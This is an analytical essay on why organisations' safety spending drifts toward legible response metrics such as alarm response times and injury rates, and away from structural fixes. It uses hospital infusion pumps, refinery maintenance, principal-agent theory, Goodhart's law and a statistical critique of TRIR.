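# Why safety spending drifts toward countable response measures instead of structural fixes

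## What counts as a response metric and what counts as a structural fix

Organisations that run dangerous operations can spend safety money on detecting trouble and responding quickly, or on changing equipment and work so that trouble cannot start or cannot do much harm. Hospitals, refineries, computer-security teams and artificial intelligence (AI) developers all face this choice. Detection and response tend to produce figures, such as the number of alarms answered or the minutes taken to respond. A removed hazard produces no events, and so usually no figures. Money, staff and attention may therefore drift toward the work that yields figures, further than its effect on risk would justify. Economists can explain such a drift, since people put effort where others can see and reward it, but this doesn't establish that the drift happens.

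After surgery, for example, many hospitals connect the patient to a pump that releases an opioid at the press of a button, and too much opioid can stop a person breathing. One hospital might put a breathing monitor at each bed and work on getting nurses to the alarm sooner. Another might buy pumps that will not start an infusion above a set dose. The first hospital can publish its response times every month, but the second has little to publish because its results are mostly overdoses that did not happen.

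A "smart" infusion pump uses both approaches. It checks the dose a nurse enters against limits that the hospital has set. If the dose is above a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override. If it is above a hard limit, the pump forces the nurse to cancel. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in one newborn intensive care unit between 2014 and 2016. Nurses overrode 79% of the roughly 10,000 warnings about high doses. The hard limits stopped all 160 attempts to exceed them, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose. Many of the overridden doses were only 20–50% above the soft limit and well below the hard one, so the overrides are weaker evidence of danger than they look. Still, unlike the hard limits, the warnings worked only when a nurse acted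 on them.

### Definitions

A legible metric is a number that is easy to collect and that an outsider can interpret without expert judgement. Response metrics are legible metrics that measure how fast or how often an organisation reacts to trouble. A structural fix is a change that removes a hazard, or limits the harm it can do, without relying on anyone being vigilant at the time.

A response metric is a number and a structural fix is a change in the world, so the spending choice is between things money can buy, not between a metric and a fix. For example, extra night nurses will reduce the response time, but new pumps may not change it.

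Safety professionals already distinguish between lagging and leading indicators, which sounds similar but divides measures differently. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, defines lagging indicators as measures of past events, such as injury rates, and leading indicators as proactive measures of how well safety activities are working. A leading indicator can be a response metric, although readers sometimes take "leading" to mean that it addresses the cause. OSHA's first example of a good leading indicator is the time an employer takes to respond to a hazard report.

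Another of OSHA's examples includes both kinds of work. On a hypothetical assembly line, trips and falls, mostly over tools and air hoses, injured 22 workers in a year. The employer starts counting daily floor clean-ups. In one version, falls decline but continue, so the employer buys reels that retract the hoses automatically and considers battery tools, which would eliminate the hoses. The clean-up count is a useful leading indicator. The reels and battery tools are structural fixes, and they would reduce the amount of clean-up work to be counted.

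### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. The best-known version is the five-level *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research.

Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, as when a printer switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks, though the replacement may bring risks of its own. Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but use barriers or ventilation to keep it away from people. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or slower production lines. Personal protective equipment, such as respirators and hard hats, ranks last because it works only if people wear it correctly every time.

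NIOSH prefers the upper three levels because they work "without significant human interaction", which is nearly the definition of a structural fix. Hospitals use a similar ranking, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) bases on how much an action depends on people remembering to perform it.

The remedy for one infusion pump hazard moved up the hierarchy over about two decades. If a nurse took the tubing out of an older pump without first closing a clamp by hand, the drug could run freely into the patient. The remedy at that time was administrative, because it relied on nurses remembering the clamp. ECRI Institute, which evaluates medical devices, recounts in TechNation that it called for safeguards in 1982, that manufacturers then developed tubing that closes itself, and that by 1997 it rated pumps without such tubing unacceptable. ISMP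 Canada reports that from January 2003 surveyors checked every accredited US hospital for free-flow protection. ECRI says the risk has fallen a great deal but remains. Parts break, the mechanism sometimes fails to engage, and some nurses have stopped closing the manual clamp, perhaps because they trust the pump.

The evidence for the ranking itself is fairly good for workplace injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015 and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially where no one at the workplace had to decide to use them. Training alone was ineffective. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the categories were broad.

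The ranking is more doubtful in hospitals. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, point out that "training" covers everything from a lecture to a full team simulation, and that a control has to fit its hazard. If staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may help more than any new equipment. They conclude that the hierarchy is not valid when applied straightforwardly to clinical work. Their data cannot settle this, because they classified the controls that hospital teams planned and did not measure their effects. But the point about fit seems right, so a measure's level in the hierarchy is a presumption about its effect that evidence can overturn.

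### A difference of degree

Many safety measures fall between a response and a structural fix. A training guide, *Alaris® PCA module*, describes a pump that monitors the patient's oxygen or carbon dioxide readings and, when they cross a set limit, sounds an alarm and automatically pauses the opioid. The pause is a response because it comes after something has started to go wrong, but it is also engineered into the pump, so it happens whether or not a nurse is near.

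The California Department of Industrial Relations' refinery regulation, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, ranks safety measures on a finer scale that handles such cases better than a two-way split. Inherent safety ranks highest and covers changes that eliminate or permanently reduce a hazard, such as redesigning a high-pressure system to run at ordinary pressure. Passive safeguards rank next and work without any device having to operate, as a wall around a tank of flammable liquid does. Active safeguards, which detect a deviation and respond to it, rank third, and procedural safeguards, which include training and emergency response, rank last. Alarms and automatic shut-offs are both classed as active, but for the question of drift they should be ranked some way apart, because only an alarm needs a person to act.

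Hard limits are a matter of degree too, because a limit that clinicians can bypass still relies on their vigilance, though less of it. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the main US hospital accreditor, explains that a clinician who reaches a hard limit can program the infusion as "basic", outside the safety software. In the newborn unit that Melton and colleagues studied, staff started 13% of infusions in that mode, partly because the pump's drug library lacked many of the fluids in use.

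Structural fixes can often be counted too, if they intercept an event rather than prevent it. Maddox, Danello and colleagues report in *Intravenous Infusion Safety Initiative* that a safeguard built into the pumps in one US hospital system logged 166 averted overdoses in its first nine months. Such counts need careful reading. When Melton and colleagues checked 20 hard stops by hand, five were attempts to run the pump fast to fill the tubing. The self-closing tubing produces no such count, because it prevents free flow of the drug and the pump could not detect free flow anyway.

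A score from an AI safety evaluation is neither a response nor a structural fix. The evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, which informs the developer but leaves the model as dangerous as before. The score reduces risk only through a decision that depends on it, such as a rule against selling models that score above some threshold. Scores are relevant here because, like response times, they are easy to understand and so can attract money.

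### Three claims that need separate evidence

The complaint about drift combines three claims, about where resources go, what the numbers measure and whether the spending is good value for money. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim about resources is that money, staff and attention move toward what people can count. Budgets or staffing records over several years would test it, as would a comparison of spending before and after someone introduces a metric. A snapshot is much weaker evidence. In the four hospitals that Liberati and colleagues studied, 35 of 42 planned controls were administrative, six were engineering and one was a substitution. These figures don't show a change over time, and many of the 35, such as clearer roles and reorganised wards, are not especially countable. The mix may also have another cause. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution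 are hardest to bring into an existing process and may be cheapest at the design stage, so an old hospital or plant may have few structural options left. Stable or rising structural budgets in organisations that watch their metrics closely would count against the claim. So would more cases like the self-closing tubing, where buyers and accreditors pushed the structural change through, although Infection Control Today's *Malfunctioning IV devices prove fatal* reported that at one point an estimated 200,000 US pumps lacked the inexpensive clamp.

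The claim about measurement is that response metrics track severe risk poorly. Researchers who filmed 551 hours of care in a children's hospital counted 11,745 monitor alarms, only 50 of which required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The median response time was 10.4 minutes. An average over all those alarms mostly measures how quickly nurses respond to alarms that require no action, so it could improve even if nurses reached the other 50 no sooner.

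Compliance figures can mislead in a similar way. *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (Fazio and Firestone, 2020) describes a 69-year-old man on an opioid pump who was awake at 02:45, unresponsive at 04:05, and died even though staff had checked him at the prescribed intervals. A single death cannot show how well a metric predicts deaths in general, and there is reason to expect some metrics, such as response time to hazard reports, to do better. OSHA argues that slow responses discourage workers from reporting hazards, which leaves those hazards in place. The claim about measurement would be wrong if sites with better numbers also had fewer deaths and disasters, in samples large enough to tell.

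The claim about value is that the neglected structural work would have cut more risk for the same money. This is the hardest claim to establish because it requires knowing the effects and costs of both kinds of work. Dyreborg and colleagues' review compares injuries prevented, but not injuries prevented per dollar. NIOSH says engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, which favors structural work over a long enough period. Maddox and colleagues multiplied 328 averted high-risk overdoses by $6,000 each to estimate that their pumps saved $1,968,000 over six months. Even if every overdose would have reached a patient and cost that much, the estimate does not show what the money spent on the pumps would have achieved if spent on nurses.

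Structural purchases can also achieve little. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital-wide survey that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. Response work can be part of a large improvement. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a before-and-after study in which severe opioid reactions fell from 3.08 to 0.64 per 10,000 patients after a hospital introduced carbon dioxide monitoring together with pumps that pause themselves. Because the hospital introduced both at once, the study cannot separate their effects. Head-to-head comparisons in which faster response prevented as much severe harm as a structural change, at equal or lower cost, would be direct evidence against the claim about value.

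### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

- Economic and organisational theory can show why a sensible manager might favour countable work, but not that managers do.
- Statistical studies of industrial injury rates can show how much of a rate is chance and whether it moves with deaths.
- Accident investigations can show what a company measured and what it neglected before a disaster, though companies that did the same and escaped never enter the record.
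- Audits of hospital records can show which corrective actions hospitals choose after harm, and less often whether the actions worked.
- Trials and natural experiments can show what a target or a structural change caused in the places that adopted it.
- Surveys and operating records from computer security can show what teams say they measure and pay for, and sometimes how attackers got in anyway.
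- The figures that AI developers publish can show what those companies measure and are willing to disclose, which may differ from what they spend money on.

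## Theory: why organisations favour work whose results can be counted

When an employer can measure one part of a job but not another, paying for the measured part can make the job as a whole go worse. Economists call this the multitask problem, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out when it occurs. One of the paper's main examples is a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A safety engineer who both handles alerts and redesigns equipment is in a similar position, because the employer can easily count only the alerts.

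### Two tasks, one measure

Suppose the engineer spends t₁ hours a week on alerts and t₂ hours on redesign. The employer has a measure of the alert work, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, but no measure of the redesign. The engineer earns a salary β plus a reward α for each unit of x. The personal cost of the work to the engineer, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total hours, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people work willingly up to some number of hours and need a reward only to go beyond it.

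The engineer then chooses hours to maximise

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, where r is the engineer's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the error. It doesn't affect the split of hours. An extra hour earns α if spent on alerts and nothing if spent on redesign, and is equally tiring either way. So for any α above zero, the engineer stops redesigning and handles alerts until the cost of another hour reaches α.

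Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer willingly works 40 hours and that working T hours in total has a cost of (T − 40)²/2, so the marginal cost of an hour is T − 40. With a reward of 5 per hour of alert work, the engineer works 45 hours, all on alerts. With no reward, the engineer works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the employer can ask for 25 on alerts and 15 on redesign. The reward therefore adds 20 hours of alert work, which the employer sees, and removes 15 hours of redesign that the employer doesn't see.

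This is why weak rewards can be best. If the job is worth nothing to the employer without some redesign, any positive α produces a worthless result, however hard the engineer works, and a negative α leads the engineer to drop the alert work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat salary then beats every other linear scheme, even if the employee doesn't mind risk at all. The result doesn't depend on the figure being a poor measure. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2018) concludes that employers may do best to attach no incentive even to an activity they can measure perfectly.

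The all-or-nothing outcome comes from treating hours as perfectly interchangeable. If the cost depends on the two tasks separately, as C(t₁, t₂), a stronger reward usually drains the other task by degrees. The engineer does redesign up to the point where another hour of it would start to feel costly, and each extra hour on alerts brings that point closer. It displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ hours of redesign, where C₁₂ is how much alert work raises the marginal cost of redesign and C₂₂ is how fast that cost rises with redesign itself. The best reward is then

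α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour on alerts and on redesign. The top line is the value of an alert hour minus the value of the redesign it displaces. If an alert hour is worth 10, a redesign hour is worth 30, and each alert hour displaces half an hour of redesign, the top line is 10 − 15 = −5. The employer would do better to discourage alert work than to reward it.

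The best reward on alerts depends on the sign of C₁₂. If handling alerts makes redesign easier, for instance because the engineer learns what keeps breaking, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher than it would be if alerts were the engineer's only task. Response work probably helps structural work in some workplaces and competes with it in others.

Few safety teams earn a bonus for each alert, but α can stand for any reward that depends on the figure, including promotion, next year's budget or an easier quarterly review. Holmstrom gives BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill as an example. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, successful exploration was easy to measure, and a slight delay in repairing a backup system may have seemed to carry little risk. He calls this pressure "likely one of the culprits", among several explanations.

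Predicting drift from this theory is difficult because an employer who understands the multitask problem will weaken the reward, and some firms behave as if they understand it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where a franchisee, who owns the long-term value of the restaurant, keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive on sales or profit. They argue that a strong incentive would lead the manager to neglect the parts of the business that are hard to value. They also show that an employer can split the work, giving the easily measured tasks and strong rewards to one person and the rest to another. That helps, but whoever divides the budget between the two then faces the same problem.

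So the model explains the drift only if something keeps the reward for countable work higher than a well-informed employer would set it. Managers might not see the harm this does, or they might be under pressure from outsiders who can see only the figures.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is a different idea, though people often use it to explain this sort of failure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. McIntyre (2000) traces this general restatement to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

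Goodhart's law is about a measure that stops tracking its goal. In the multitask problem the measure can stay perfectly accurate while other work suffers. Suppose a hospital rewards nurses for answering alarms quickly. If they start silencing alarms from the doorway, the response time no longer reflects care of the patient, and that is Goodhart's law. If they really do reach patients sooner and check them properly, but no longer have time to correct the settings that cause most of the false alarms, the response time is honest and the hospital has a multitask problem. An audit of response times would catch the silenced alarms and do nothing about the settings. It might even make the neglect worse, since an employer has reason to put a stronger reward on a figure it trusts. (In the formula above, a smaller σ² raises α whenever the top line is positive.)

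Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the link between measure and goal can break:

- Picking the best scorers also picks the lucky ones, which is a serious matter where accidents are rare.
- A relationship that holds over the usual range may fail at extreme values.
- An intervention may change the causes that made the measure informative.
- People with aims of their own may work on the number directly.

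Wells Fargo measured its branch managers daily on selling extra products to existing customers, and Holmstrom recounts that some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

How much harm comes from pursuing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of that gap's distribution is critical. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm, and find that long tails favour harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis with a benign case. Long tails seem likely in safety, because one explosion can do more harm than decades of cuts and sprains, but this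 is a guess about accidents that a theorem can't confirm.

### The capability trap

Managers can also neglect improvement even when nobody rewards them for neglecting it and everyone agrees that improvement is worth more. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain how this happens and call the result the capability trap. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars.

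In their model, performance depends on how many hours people work and how much each hour achieves, which they call capability. Capability grows as people spend time on improvement and erodes if nobody maintains it. They write mostly about output, but for a safety team, the hours of work would be hours spent handling incidents, and a structural fix would raise capability by reducing how many incidents occur.

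Four feedback loops connect these quantities. When performance falls short of what managers want, they can press people to put in more hours, which raises output at once and closes the gap. This is the "work harder" loop. In the "work smarter" loop, managers press people to improve the process. This closes the gap more durably, but people first have to find the root causes, then devise and test remedies. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for simple processes, such as the yield of machines in a workshop, and at several years or more for complex ones, such as product development.

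The "reinvestment" loop exists because hours are limited, and it reinforces whichever way the organisation is already heading. If improvement succeeds, the gap shrinks and people have more time for further improvement. If managers rely on hard work instead, people give up improvement time, capability decays, the gap widens, and managers rely on hard work even more.

The "shortcuts" loop explains why organisations so often let their capability decline. Skipping maintenance, training or documentation frees hours immediately, but capability declines only weeks or months later. A supervisor who puts off maintenance therefore gets what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period", when output is higher, costs are lower and the shortcut looks like good management.

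They simulated a hypothetical process twice from the same starting point. In one run, people shifted effort from improvement to work, and performance jumped, then fell below its starting level as capability eroded. In the other, they shifted effort to improvement, and performance dipped before settling at a permanently higher level. The simulation used no data from a real plant, so it shows that the four loops are enough to produce the trap, but not how often organisations fall into it.

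Repenning and Sterman argue that experience teaches managers to blame workers for problems caused by the process. People look for causes close in time and place to the effect, so a manager who sees a machine operator turning out defects tends to blame the operator, even if the cause is a poor maintenance procedure. Suppose the manager then demands the equivalent of six more hours of work per person each week. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and the other four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that each person had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true figure.

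Workers hide their shortcuts, which makes the error harder to correct. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". When managers find the shortcuts, they take them as proof that the workers need closer monitoring. Over time, the organisation promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and those people tend to promote others like themselves.

Two of the cases describe a way to break this cycle. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Earlier cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so equipment broke down more often and repairs took up the time mechanics needed for planned work. A Du Pont team built a simulation game that let employees experience the whole cycle in a few hours. At plants that adopted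 the team's programme by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7%. Repenning and Sterman don't explain how plants came to adopt it, and part of the difference may be due to managers who already cared more about maintenance.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, started using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which the managers expected because they had seen it happen in the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to about a quarter of their earlier levels. There was no comparison refinery, and from 1996 the employees were also working under the threat of closure, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the programme. Still, the initial rise in costs and the large fall in failures that followed fit the model.

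These cases are mostly about reliability and cost, with safety as a by-product. A later conference abstract, *The Capability Trap*, suggests that the same loops operate in public transport, foster care and health care. It notes that empirical work had centred on manufacturing and petrochemicals, and it offers the new cases to prompt research rather than as definitive evidence.

### A worked example

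A small calculation shows how much the delay matters. A team has 100 hours a week and receives 20 incidents a week, each taking 4 hours, which leaves 20 hours spare. A structural fix would take 80 hours to build and would save 8 hours a week by preventing 2 incidents.

If the team builds the fix from its spare hours, it finishes at the end of week 4. The savings start in week 5.

| End of week | Hours spent on the fix | Hours saved so far | Balance |
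|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| 13 | 80 | 72 | −8 |
| 14 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 52 | 80 | 384 | +304 |

A quarterly review at week 13 shows a small loss, while a yearly review shows a return of almost five times the investment. The quarterly reviewer would also see the team handling 18 incidents a week instead of 20, which looks like less work. If the team had spent its spare hours on answering incidents faster, it would have a better response time to show for the quarter.

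Reinvestment makes the quarterly picture worse still. Suppose the team puts every hour it frees into further fixes, each with the same cost and effect as the first. The second takes just under three weeks, and the team completes its fifth during week 13. Incidents have by then halved to 10 a week. But the balance sheet for the quarter shows 400 hours spent on completed fixes and only about 174 hours saved. (Real fixes would presumably get harder to find, so this is an upper limit on how fast things could go.)

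In the same example, the team falls into the trap if neglected equipment raises the number of weekly incidents by one each month. Its 20 spare hours are gone after five months, and from then on it can build the fix only by leaving incidents unanswered, which is much harder to ask a manager to approve.

### Outsiders who need numbers

Boards, regulators and voters often have to rely on quarterly figures because, unlike a manager inside the team, they lack the knowledge to judge the work itself.

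Organisations need what the political scientist James C. Scott calls legibility. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he contrasts local names for people and places, which work very well for knowledgeable locals, with the names that states impose, which let an official "stranger" identify anyone in many different localities. Similarly, a maintenance engineer may know exactly which valve to worry about. A director responsible for thirty plants can compare their response times but can't do much with each engineer's separate worries.

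The historian Theodore Porter makes a similar point about numbers in science and bureaucracy. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he says that tacit knowledge works best within close-knit groups, whereas explicit and impersonal reasoning suits audiences far outside them. His university page, *Theodore Porter*, links the habit of basing public decisions on calculation to a political culture that distrusts elites and, to some extent, experts. If so, outsiders who distrust the specialists will be the most likely to want numbers. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power says that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control and not the work underneath, which encourages organisations to build systems that are easy to audit.

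A flat salary works in the multitask model because the employer knows the best split of hours and can ask for it. A board that doesn't know the best split has to choose between trusting the team and rewarding the results it can see. Rewarding visible results is reasonable, because without any figures the board could not tell a team that quietly prevents accidents from one that does nothing. Disasters are rare, so even several years without one would not show which kind of team it has. But the board may then reward visible results more strongly than a well-informed manager would.

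Scott and Porter write about states, science and bureaucracies in general, so applying their arguments to safety budgets is an extrapolation, though a plausible one for boards and regulators. Natural experiments could test whether voters reward visible response over prevention.

### When response is the better purchase

Even if all of these mechanisms are real, organisations could still be spending about the right amount on response. Under some common conditions, a well-run organisation would choose to spend much more on response than on structural fixes.

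The strongest reason is that organisations often don't know which hazards will cause accidents. A fix removes one known hazard, while a good response team can deal with whatever happens. Suppose a system has 50 possible faults, each with a 2% chance of causing an accident this year, so the team expects one accident in total. Spending 80 hours to eliminate one fault prevents 0.02 accidents on average. If spending the same 80 hours on training and equipment would halve the harm from any accident, it would reduce expected harm as much as preventing half an accident, which is 25 times the benefit of the fix. Fixing a fault becomes the better choice only when the team learns where the danger is. If one fault accounts for 60% of the expected accidents, fixing it prevents 0.6 of an accident, which is better than the training. Responding to incidents is one of the main ways a team learns this, so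 it can make sense to invest in response first.

The time a fix takes also matters. The fix in the worked example takes 80 hours, and it soon saves more than that because it prevents two incidents a week. If it prevented only one incident a quarter, it would save 16 hours a year and take five years to make up the 80 hours.

Many systems don't stay the same for five years. The fix in the example has to last at least 10 weeks after completion to break even, or 20 weeks if it has only an even chance of working. Repenning and Sterman, who don't advocate firefighting, accept that improvement efforts don't always find the root cause, that experiments often fail, and that gains in capability wear off sooner where products and people change quickly. A software company that rewrites its systems every few months may be right to invest in fast repair, but that choice is much harder to justify for a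 refinery that will run the same unit for thirty years.

Some incidents also can't wait. When a production line that serves an important customer stops, it makes sense to have the crew fix it rather than send them on a training course. Repenning and Sterman consider working harder a reasonable response to sudden breakdowns, and object only when it becomes routine.

Finally, an organisation may have already made its best structural fixes. A plant that has removed its worst hazards might spend nearly all its remaining budget on response, because the next fix would be expensive and achieve little.

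### The marginal condition

What separates an efficient allocation from drift is the value of the next pound, whatever the shares of the budget. Let L(R, S) be the expected loss from accidents when an organisation spends R on response and S on structural work. With a fixed budget, and some money going to each, the split is efficient when the last pound spent on either reduces the expected loss by the same amount:

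−∂L/∂R = −∂L/∂S

Spending everything on response is efficient if the last pound still does more good there than the first pound of structural work would. Drift means spending money on response when it would reduce the loss by more if spent on structural work. So an organisation that spends 90% of its safety budget on response may be spending efficiently, and one that spends 50% may be drifting. A similar condition holds in Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat-salary case. The employer asks for the split of hours that makes the job most valuable, so an extra hour is worth the same in both tasks unless the best split leaves one out entirely.

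For a structural fix, the reduction in loss has to include future years, adjusted for the chance that the fix fails or becomes obsolete. Review periods leave out these later reductions. At week 13, the manager in the worked example can show only 72 of the 384 hours that the fix saves in its first year, or about 19%. If response work shows its whole benefit immediately, and the manager spends so as to equalise the benefits visible by the review, structural work has to be more than five times as productive at the margin to get funded. A longer review period or a reviewer who understood the work would narrow the gap.

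The condition is hard to check because nobody observes the losses that one more pound would have prevented. The most telling cases are cheap fixes that people knew about but didn't make. At the Lima refinery, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant from burning off butane, and saved $1.5 million a year. According to Repenning and Sterman, people on the team had known about the waste and how to fix it for eight years. This is a single case that the programme's supporters had every reason to publicise, and it involved money and pollution more than injuries. But the hazard was known, the fix was cheap and the refinery was not changing quickly, so none of the arguments for response can explain the delay.

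## Statistical studies: what injury rates can and cannot show

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is probably the most widely used metric in workplace safety. It is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 working hours, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Under US rules, an injury at work is recordable if it needs more than first aid or leads to loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties or a transfer. A firm with three recordable injuries in 350,000 hours has a TRIR of 3 × 200,000 ÷ 350,000, or 1.71.

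TRIR measures how often people get hurt, not how fast anyone responds, and an employer can lower it with structural fixes such as the retracting hoses in OSHA's example. So if TRIR shifts safety spending, it probably shifts it toward preventing frequent minor injuries and away from hazards that rarely hurt anyone but can kill many people at once. Whether that shift is a mistake depends on how well TRIR tracks the risk of severe harm.

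Companies use TRIR to choose contractors, judge managers and report to investors. Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks*, read 40 company sustainability reports from 2021, mostly from construction and energy firms. They found a TRIR in 80% of them, but only three companies gave any data on leading indicators. They are critics of the rate, yet they concede that it is objective, easy to communicate and consistent across industries. INGAA (2024), the US gas pipeline association, likewise attributes the rate's dominance to its being well established and easy to standardise, while calling heavy reliance on it "highly problematic". (Hallowell advises the association, so the two sources aren't independent.)

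### How much of the rate is chance

The best-known attack on the rate is by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. A journal version, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), followed. Part of their argument needs no data at all. If injuries happen independently, with the same very small probability in every hour of work, the number of injuries in a period follows a Poisson distribution. Where the true average is λ, the probability of exactly N injuries is

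P(N) = λᴺe^(−λ) / N!

A firm that works 200,000 hours a year and has a true average of one injury per 200,000 hours has a 37% chance of having no injuries in a given year, a 37% chance of having exactly one, and a 26% chance of having two or more. So even if nothing about its safety changes, the firm will report no injuries in more than a third of years and at least double its true rate in about one year in four.

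The same reasoning can be used to estimate the true rate from the count. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that for a firm with one injury in 200,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval is 0.18 to 5.66, so the true rate could be a fifth of the reported figure or more than five times as high. If the firm has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its count doubles, but the new interval of 0.55 to 7.29 mostly overlaps the first.

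Larger firms' injury rates are more precise, but still not precise enough for the comparisons that clients make. One of the paper's invented companies has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, and another has 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a TRIR of 0.8. The second looks nearly twice as safe, but the confidence intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap considerably. Overlap doesn't prove that the two rates are the same, so a direct comparison is useful. The first company worked 14% of the combined hours. If both companies had the same true rate, the first would still have seven or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. The figures weakly suggest that the second company is safer, but a client who chose it on this evidence alone would be taking a gamble.

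The precision of an injury rate depends on the number of injuries behind it. With N injuries, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√N times the rate. To report a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.0 to one decimal place, a firm needs a margin of about 0.05 either way, or 5%, so N must be (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,540 injuries. A TRIR of 1.0 means one injury per 200,000 hours worked, so that many injuries would take about 300 million hours, or a year's work for more than 150,000 people. A second decimal place requires a hundred times as many hours, about 30 billion. Companies still report two decimal places; in May 2026, *Beyond TRIR*, from the large US builder Suffolk, gave the company's record-low rate as 1.01.

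The size of improvement needed to rule out chance as a likely explanation matters more to a manager. A firm with 5,000 workers and a TRIR of 1.0 has about 50 injuries a year. That count would have to fall by more than a third, to about 32, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference between two years. Few safety programmes reduce injuries that much in a year. The Poisson model also understates the uncertainty, because some injuries happen in clusters, as when one van crash hurts four people.

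Hallowell and colleagues accept that the rate is still meaningful for comparing whole industries over long periods, because there are then enough injuries for chance to matter little.

### Past rates, future rates and deaths

The other part of the argument uses real data, ten construction firms' monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. Hallowell and colleagues put the total at 3.26 trillion hours.

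A total of 3.26 trillion hours can't be right for ten firms. It comes to about 217 billion hours a year, or 109 million full-time employees, more than ten times the US construction workforce. By comparison, 61 large organisations that report to CII, a construction research body, together worked 1.9 billion hours in 2024. "Trillion" may be a mistake for "billion", since 3.26 billion hours works out at about 11,000 workers per firm, but this is a guess. The 2020 version gives the same total, although its opening page refers to 17 years of data and its main text to 15. Both versions refer readers to a doctoral dissertation by Rico Salas, a co-author, for the details of the method.

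The size of the dataset affects how much weight to give the findings about prediction and deaths, but it doesn't affect the Poisson calculations.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to each firm's past rates and checked how well it forecast later ones. The best model predicted the observed TRIR in only 2–4% of trials, from which they conclude that the rate is "96% to 98% random". That phrase suggests that almost none of the variation between periods is real, but the test measured how often a forecast was right. Even a forecaster who knew that a firm's true average was exactly 50 injuries a year would predict the exact number for a given year less than 6% of the time. The papers don't say how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, so it's hard to know what the percentage means. Their other result, that reasonable predictions needed at least 100 months of data, is easier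 to use. Most firms change their managers, projects and safety programmes in that time.

Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths, and infer that minor injuries and deaths "occur for different reasons". The finding is plausible, but the inference doesn't follow, because noise alone could hide a strong relationship. If only 4% of the variation in a measure reflects real differences in risk, its expected correlation with any other measure is at most √0.04, or 0.2, even if the underlying risks are perfectly correlated. Death counts are noisy too, which lowers that maximum further.

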